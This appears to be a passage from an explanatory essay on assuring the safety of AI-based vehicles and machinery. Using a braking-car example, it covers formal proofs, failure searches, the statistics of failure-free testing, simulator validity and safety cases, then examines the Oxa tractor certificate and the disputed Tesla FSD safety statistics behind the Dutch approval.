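The largest test of these ideas may be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA that began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. It originally set out to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple, who then led the programme, said it had dropped its machine-learning track because he expected many of the necessary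 AI capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help (ARIA, 2025).

In May 2026 the current director, Ammann, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where she sees an urgent need and good prospects. Earlier verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. Cars, robots and power grids are to follow as the tools mature.

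### Can anyone prove a world model true?

The main objection is that a proof applies to the world model, and nobody can prove that a model of an open environment is true. Software is a good place to start because people wrote the rules that a program follows, whereas no such rules determine what may lie on a road. The Singapore Consensus itself says that verifiable models of an AI system's surroundings are still hard to build.

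Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model need not be complete, only as detailed as the specification and the setting demand. Where feasible, it should be cautious and allow for more outcomes than can really happen. The braking proof does this by assuming a deceleration of 6 m/s² for a car that usually achieves 8.

More cautious assumptions would slow the car, however. To cover ice as well, the model would have to assume braking of only 1 m/s². With 60 m of visibility, the car could then never exceed 39 km/h, even on a dry road. The model would still leave out an obstacle that rolls towards the car, and designers can't make cautious assumptions about a quantity they have overlooked.

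Under Ammann's plan, trust ultimately depends on the specifications and assumptions, and the plan includes tools to help people check these for hidden errors. It also includes monitors that compare observations with the world model during operation. These would help in a slowly changing system such as a power grid, where operators may have time to react. On the wet road described earlier, however, the error can be detected only when the car starts to brake, which is too late. A rain sensor could give an earlier warning, but designers would include one only if they had anticipated the problem of rain.

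## Testing the remaining risk and arguing the safety case

No proof can show that every approach starts inside the operating domain, that the camera meets its contract, or that worn brakes still deliver 6 m/s². The car's makers have to test how often these assumptions fail and then convince an assessor that the remaining risk is acceptable. Some tests are run in the conditions where failures are most likely. Others estimate how often failures occur in normal use, which takes far more runs.

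### Searching for failures

Falsification is an automated search for a run that violates the safety requirement. The search program simulates approaches and scores each one, for example by the smallest value of d − v²/2b during the approach. A negative score means that a car with the weakest permitted brakes could no longer stop in time. If thicker fog lowers the score from 5 m to 2 m, the program makes the fog thicker still or adds a low sun, and continues until the score is negative or time runs out.

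Mitra and colleagues report that industry uses falsification widely for conventional control systems, but that vision networks are too complex for the usual tools. One remedy is to replace the network with a simple function, compute the states in which a wrong output would make a safe run unsafe, and then search for inputs that make the real network fail in those states. Researchers have found failures this way in driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters.

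For the braking car, the first step removes most of the search. At 20 m/s, a single estimate below 40 m prevents a collision if it comes before the car is within 33.3 m of the obstacle. If the car takes an image every 2 m starting at 60 m, a collision requires estimates of 40 m or more at all three of 38, 36 and 34 m, so the search can ignore images taken from farther away.

Developers can fix a failure once they have found it, but the search does not show how common it is. If 200 of 1,000 runs in a search end in a collision, the failure rate is not 20%, because the program chose conditions likely to cause failures. Testers also need to know how often the dangerous conditions occur. If one approach in 10,000 involves a white lorry against a bright sky, and the car hits it half the time, this cause adds one collision in 20,000 approaches. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of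 safety, since it may have missed a small range of dangerous conditions, or the simulator may contain no white lorries.

### Counting failures and the zero-failure rule

Statistical model checking draws runs at random from a stated distribution of conditions and estimates the failure rate. The distribution can be written as a program in Scenic, the language Torfah and colleagues used to describe the taxiing aircraft's operating domain. For the car, the program might put fog in 5% of the approaches and choose the obstacle from a list of vehicles according to how often each occurs in reality. The VerifAI toolkit can draw scenes from the program, either to search for failures or to estimate their rate. Mitra and colleagues list several industrial-scale uses of Scenic and VerifAI, including the taxiing aircraft and a full-scale self-driving car tested both in simulation and on the road.

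A single simulated run of a long drive can take hours or days. Mitra and colleagues describe a way to split a long scenario into shorter ones, simulate these in parallel and combine the results without weakening the guarantee. The method applies when the safety requirement depends only on the present state and what follows. Testers have to start each part from the states in which the previous part can end. If every test of the braking car begins at 20 m/s, for example, the tests will miss cases where the car leaves a bend at 22 m/s.

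How many runs are enough? Suppose the car collides with probability p per approach, independently each time. The chance of n approaches without a collision is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free runs that a car with a failure rate of p or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which for small p is close to ln 20 / p, or about 3/p. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the testers need 2,995,731 approaches. If one approach fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

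Three million approaches at one a minute would take 5.7 years of non-stop driving. Even then, the fleet of 100,000 cars described earlier could average one collision a day.

The rule applies only to independent runs. Three million runs made up of 1,000 slight variations on each of 3,000 scenes may be worth little more than 3,000 runs, which support a failure rate no lower than one in 1,000. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever the developers retrain the network. Testers can't discard a failed run after the developers fix its cause, because the fix produces a new version with no test record. Mitra and colleagues list transferring proofs between versions of a network as an open problem, and test results seem no easier to transfer.

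### Simulation as evidence

Three million approaches are easy to simulate. A thousand computers that each run one approach a minute finish in 50 hours. But the result bounds the failure rate in the simulator, and the assessor wants to know the rate on the road:

P(unsafe on the road) ≤ P(unsafe in simulation) + q

Here q is the probability that a run is safe in simulation but would be unsafe on the road. In the study mentioned earlier, 93.3% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on a track. For a simulator with that record, q could be about one in 15, and simulating more runs would not lower it. To show directly that q is below one in a million, testers would need three million real approaches, each paired with its simulation, so simulation would not reduce the amount of real testing.

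It therefore seems sensible to rely on simulation mainly for behaviour that a modest number of measurements can confirm. Engineers can compare simulated and measured braking on a few dozen road surfaces. They have no similarly short way to check whether a simulated wet lorry at dusk looks realistic, so the evidence about the camera should come mainly from real images.

Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports on the November 2026 release of ISO/PAS 34506:2026, the first internationally agreed method for judging whether a simulator is trustworthy enough to test automated driving. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is an ISO document that needs less agreement than a full international standard. The scheme assesses the simulator's performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. For the braking car,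 an assessor might check performance by comparing simulated and measured stopping distances. Running winter tests on a simulator that its makers have validated only for dry roads would be a fault in use.

The document supports two new United Nations regulations for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests, and to show that their test environments are credible. A qualified simulator helps with an application under Regulation 185, but the manufacturer must still meet the regulation's own requirements. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the document, told Highways News that he hopes the document will expand to cover the latest simulation methods. This would be useful because some recent simulators generate images with neural networks, whose errors are as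 hard to bound as those of the camera network the simulators help to test.

### A small safety case for the braking car

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with a proof, a measurement or an inspection. For the braking car, the main claim could be that the probability of a collision each time the car approaches a stopped obstacle is at most some stated value.

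The braking proof supplies the structure of the argument. It rules out a collision as long as its assumptions hold, so a collision requires at least one of these events:

- The car is outside its operating domain, and the monitor does not detect this in time for the car to slow down.
- The car is inside the domain, but the camera network breaks its perception contract.
- The vehicle model is wrong, for instance because the brakes deliver less than 6 m/s².

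The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are related. This gives

P(collision) ≤ P(outside, undetected) + P(contract broken) + P(model wrong)

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose one approach in 200 is outside the domain, for example on ice, and the monitor misses 2% of these cases. The first term is then 0.01%. The bound from 999 recorded approaches supports 1% for the second term, and brake measurements across the fleet support 0.001% for the third.

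| Term | Camera alone | With a radar override |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain, undetected | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Contract broken | 1% | 0.01% |
| Vehicle model wrong | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Sum | 1.011% | 0.021% |

With the camera alone, perception accounts for 99% of the total. Making the brakes ten times as reliable would reduce the total only from 1.011% to 1.0101%.

The second column adds a radar override that fails in 1% of the cases where the camera breaks its contract. This lowers the perception term to the same level as the operating-domain term. Even perfect perception would then remove less than half of the remaining total, so the makers should work on the domain monitor as well.

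Because the camera and the radar may fail from the same causes, the radar's 1% failure rate has to be measured in cases where the camera has failed. Collecting the 299 camera failures needed for 95% confidence takes about 30,000 approaches, whereas testing the complete car directly for a rate of 0.021% would take only about 14,300. As with the learned monitors, splitting the risk into terms does not always save tests, but it shows the makers where to improve the car and lets them keep the brake measurements when they retrain the network.

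If each of the three terms has a bound that holds with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three hold may be as low as 85%. For 95% overall, each bound needs about 98.3% confidence, which raises the number of failure-free runs required from 3/p to about 4.1/p.

The sum is pessimistic because it counts every broken assumption as a collision, although the car will often stop in time. But it also leaves out mistakes that belong to none of the three terms. In the earlier example, the developers measured the distance from the windscreen instead of the bumper. The camera, the brakes and the domain monitor could all pass their tests, and the car would still touch the obstacle. A few drives towards a foam block would reveal the mistake, so a good safety case also includes tests of the complete car.

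In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) also use automatic emergency braking as their main example. They ask for an argument that the system's remaining risk has reached a tolerable level and stays there, and note that what is tolerable depends on the society that bears the risk. Since needless braking is dangerous too, the safety case above would need a second claim bounding how often the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

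### What assessors ask for

Traditional safety engineering relies on a responsible human who can take over, on behaviour that is repeatable enough to test, and on well-defined operating conditions. Rueß and Burton argue that these assumptions no longer hold for AI systems. Several newer documents deal with this problem:

- *ISO/PAS 8800*, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and on ISO 21448, which deals with systems that are dangerous even when nothing is broken, such as a camera network that overlooks a white lorry. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, justify their choice of data, and present an assurance argument.
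- *UL 4600*, first published in 2020, is an American standard for autonomous products. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and it lists many hazards and pitfalls that the case has to address. It prescribes neither a particular technology nor a maximum failure rate.
- *European aviation guidance* comes from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning asks applicants to define the operating domain and show that their data represent it. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not those that act largely on their own. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal for formal rules.
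- *ARP6983/ED-324* is a joint project of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, which began work on it in 2019. It concerns the process by which companies develop and certify aircraft products that contain machine learning.

For the braking car, most of this concerns the second term, the broken contract. The documents specify which evidence the makers should collect about the network, but not how low the sum has to be. Legislators have set a rough standard for cars. Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* reports that the new UN rules require automated cars to be at least as safe as a human driver.

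The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, goes further than guidance by specifying who must carry out the assessment. Browning (2026), in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, explains that manufacturers will no longer be able to certify machinery themselves if it relies on machine learning for safety functions. An independent organisation authorised by an EU member state will have to assess it before it can carry the CE mark and go on sale in Europe.

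### The certificate for Oxa's driverless tractor

Oxa, a self-driving company from Oxford, obtained one of the first certificates under the new regulation in December 2026. It covers a terminal tractor, a vehicle that moves trailers around ports and logistics yards. The tractor uses AI to detect obstacles and avoid collisions. TÜV SÜD, the German organisation that assessed it, says it had never certified machinery in which AI performs safety functions before. Oxa's founder, Paul Newman, told Browning it was a world first.

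TÜV SÜD examined the perception and collision avoidance functions and the protection against cyberattacks. Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) adds that TÜV SÜD assessed the safety architecture, including the use of AI within safety functions. Oxa also has tools for checking each software release before it goes into use. Neither account gives a failure rate, a number of test runs or a limit on perception errors. The certificate is evidence that an independent expert organisation examined the design and found that it meets the requirements, but an outsider can't use it to fill in the second row of the table above.

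The certificate divides responsibility much as the car's safety case does. Oxa, as manufacturer, takes responsibility for the whole vehicle, including the brakes and steering, not only its software. The port or warehouse operator still has to assess the risks at its own site, such as poor lighting or people on foot. If the operator uses the tractor in conditions the assessment did not consider, the certificate offers little reassurance. The first certified tractors are going to Dubai, where the regulation and the weather are different.

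An earlier case shows why the wording of such announcements matters. In July 2025, Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025) reported that another autonomous terminal tractor had been certified under the old Machinery Directive. TÜV SÜD (2025) described its work more modestly, as an assessment of the safety and cybersecurity concept that prepares for further steps towards the CE mark. According to Drastic News' *Safety and cybersecurity concept for autonomous terminal tractor tested*, the assessment covered hazards and risks, the functional safety concept and the strategy for validating it. Such an assessment can show that a plan is sound, but it doesn't measure how often the finished vehicle fails.

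### Tesla's statistics and the Dutch approval

Tesla's FSD Supervised steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches and remains responsible. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first regulator in Europe to approve it. Two months later, Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had sent RDW a link to its own safety report during the application. After the approval, Tesla also told Swedish regulators in a presentation that cars using the system travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver.

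An earlier Reuters investigation (2026) found that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with all crashes that required a tow, many of which are too mild to trigger an airbag. This comparison produced Tesla's earlier claim that its cars travel ten times as far between crashes. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the US road safety agency, repeated the calculation using only airbag crashes on both sides and got a factor of about three. In November 2025, Tesla removed its older Autopilot system from the data and lowered its claim to seven times, but kept the mismatched comparison.

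Even the factor of three does not show that the system makes driving safer. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all American vehicles, and newer cars of every make have better safety features. Tesla also counts a crash only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before it, whereas US regulators require a report if the system was on in the 30 seconds before. Tesla would therefore not count a crash that happened eight seconds after a driver took over in a dangerous situation.

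The type of road can distort the result just as much, since drivers use the system mostly on motorways. Suppose all cars, with or without the system, have one crash per 4 million km on motorways and one per million km in towns. If the system covers 90% of its distance on motorways and the average driver only 30%, the system will travel 3.1 million km between crashes and the average driver 1.3 million. It will look 2.4 times as safe, although it is no safer on either type of road.

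RDW answered that it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million km driven with the system in Europe. RDW compared the system with the most recent Tesla models without it, which largely removes the problem of vehicle age. It also checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. The Dutch transport minister, Karremans, also said that the disputed statistics were not the basis for the approval, according to Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*.

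This is much better evidence than Tesla's headline figure, but it has limits. Under the zero-failure rule, about 1,000 test runs with no failures would support a failure rate below one in 330 runs, and 1.8 million km with no serious crash would support a rate below one per 600,000 km. RDW has not published the number of failures or serious crashes. The results also apply to the system and its driver together, and a professional test driver may well watch the road more carefully than a customer.

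RDW adds that nearly 40,000 cars have since covered about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". By the same rule, this supports a rate below one relevant incident per 8 million km, but RDW does not define "relevant". The distance is also far too short to draw conclusions about deaths. If ordinary driving led to one fatal crash per 100 million km, a system five times as dangerous would still have a 30% chance of covering 24 million km without one. According to Stockopedia's report, the minister gave the distance as 24 million miles, which would be 60% farther.

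Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions. It published a safety dashboard later in the year, before a planned EU-wide vote on the system, and said it had shared the dashboard with European regulators in April. Reuters quotes the company as calling this one of the key pieces of evidence behind the Dutch approval. That can be consistent with RDW's account, since RDW says it used Tesla's data after checking it and denies only that it relied on the company's published statistics. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that the Norwegian road authority, which has seen data supplied by RDW, told drivers that Tesla's published figures make the cars look safer than the RDW data do.

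RDW won't release its test results because it believes they contain Tesla's trade secrets. In April it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June "at least as safe", without publishing figures for either statement. The European Transport Safety Council, an advocacy group, asked in *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* for evidence that the system adds a benefit beyond the crash-avoidance systems EU law already requires. To answer this, RDW would have to publish crashes and distances driven for cars using the system and for cars with only the required systems, with the same definition of a crash and separate figures for each type of road. Waymo publishes much of this for its driverless cars. It compares them with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the type of road, and submits the results to peer-reviewed journals.
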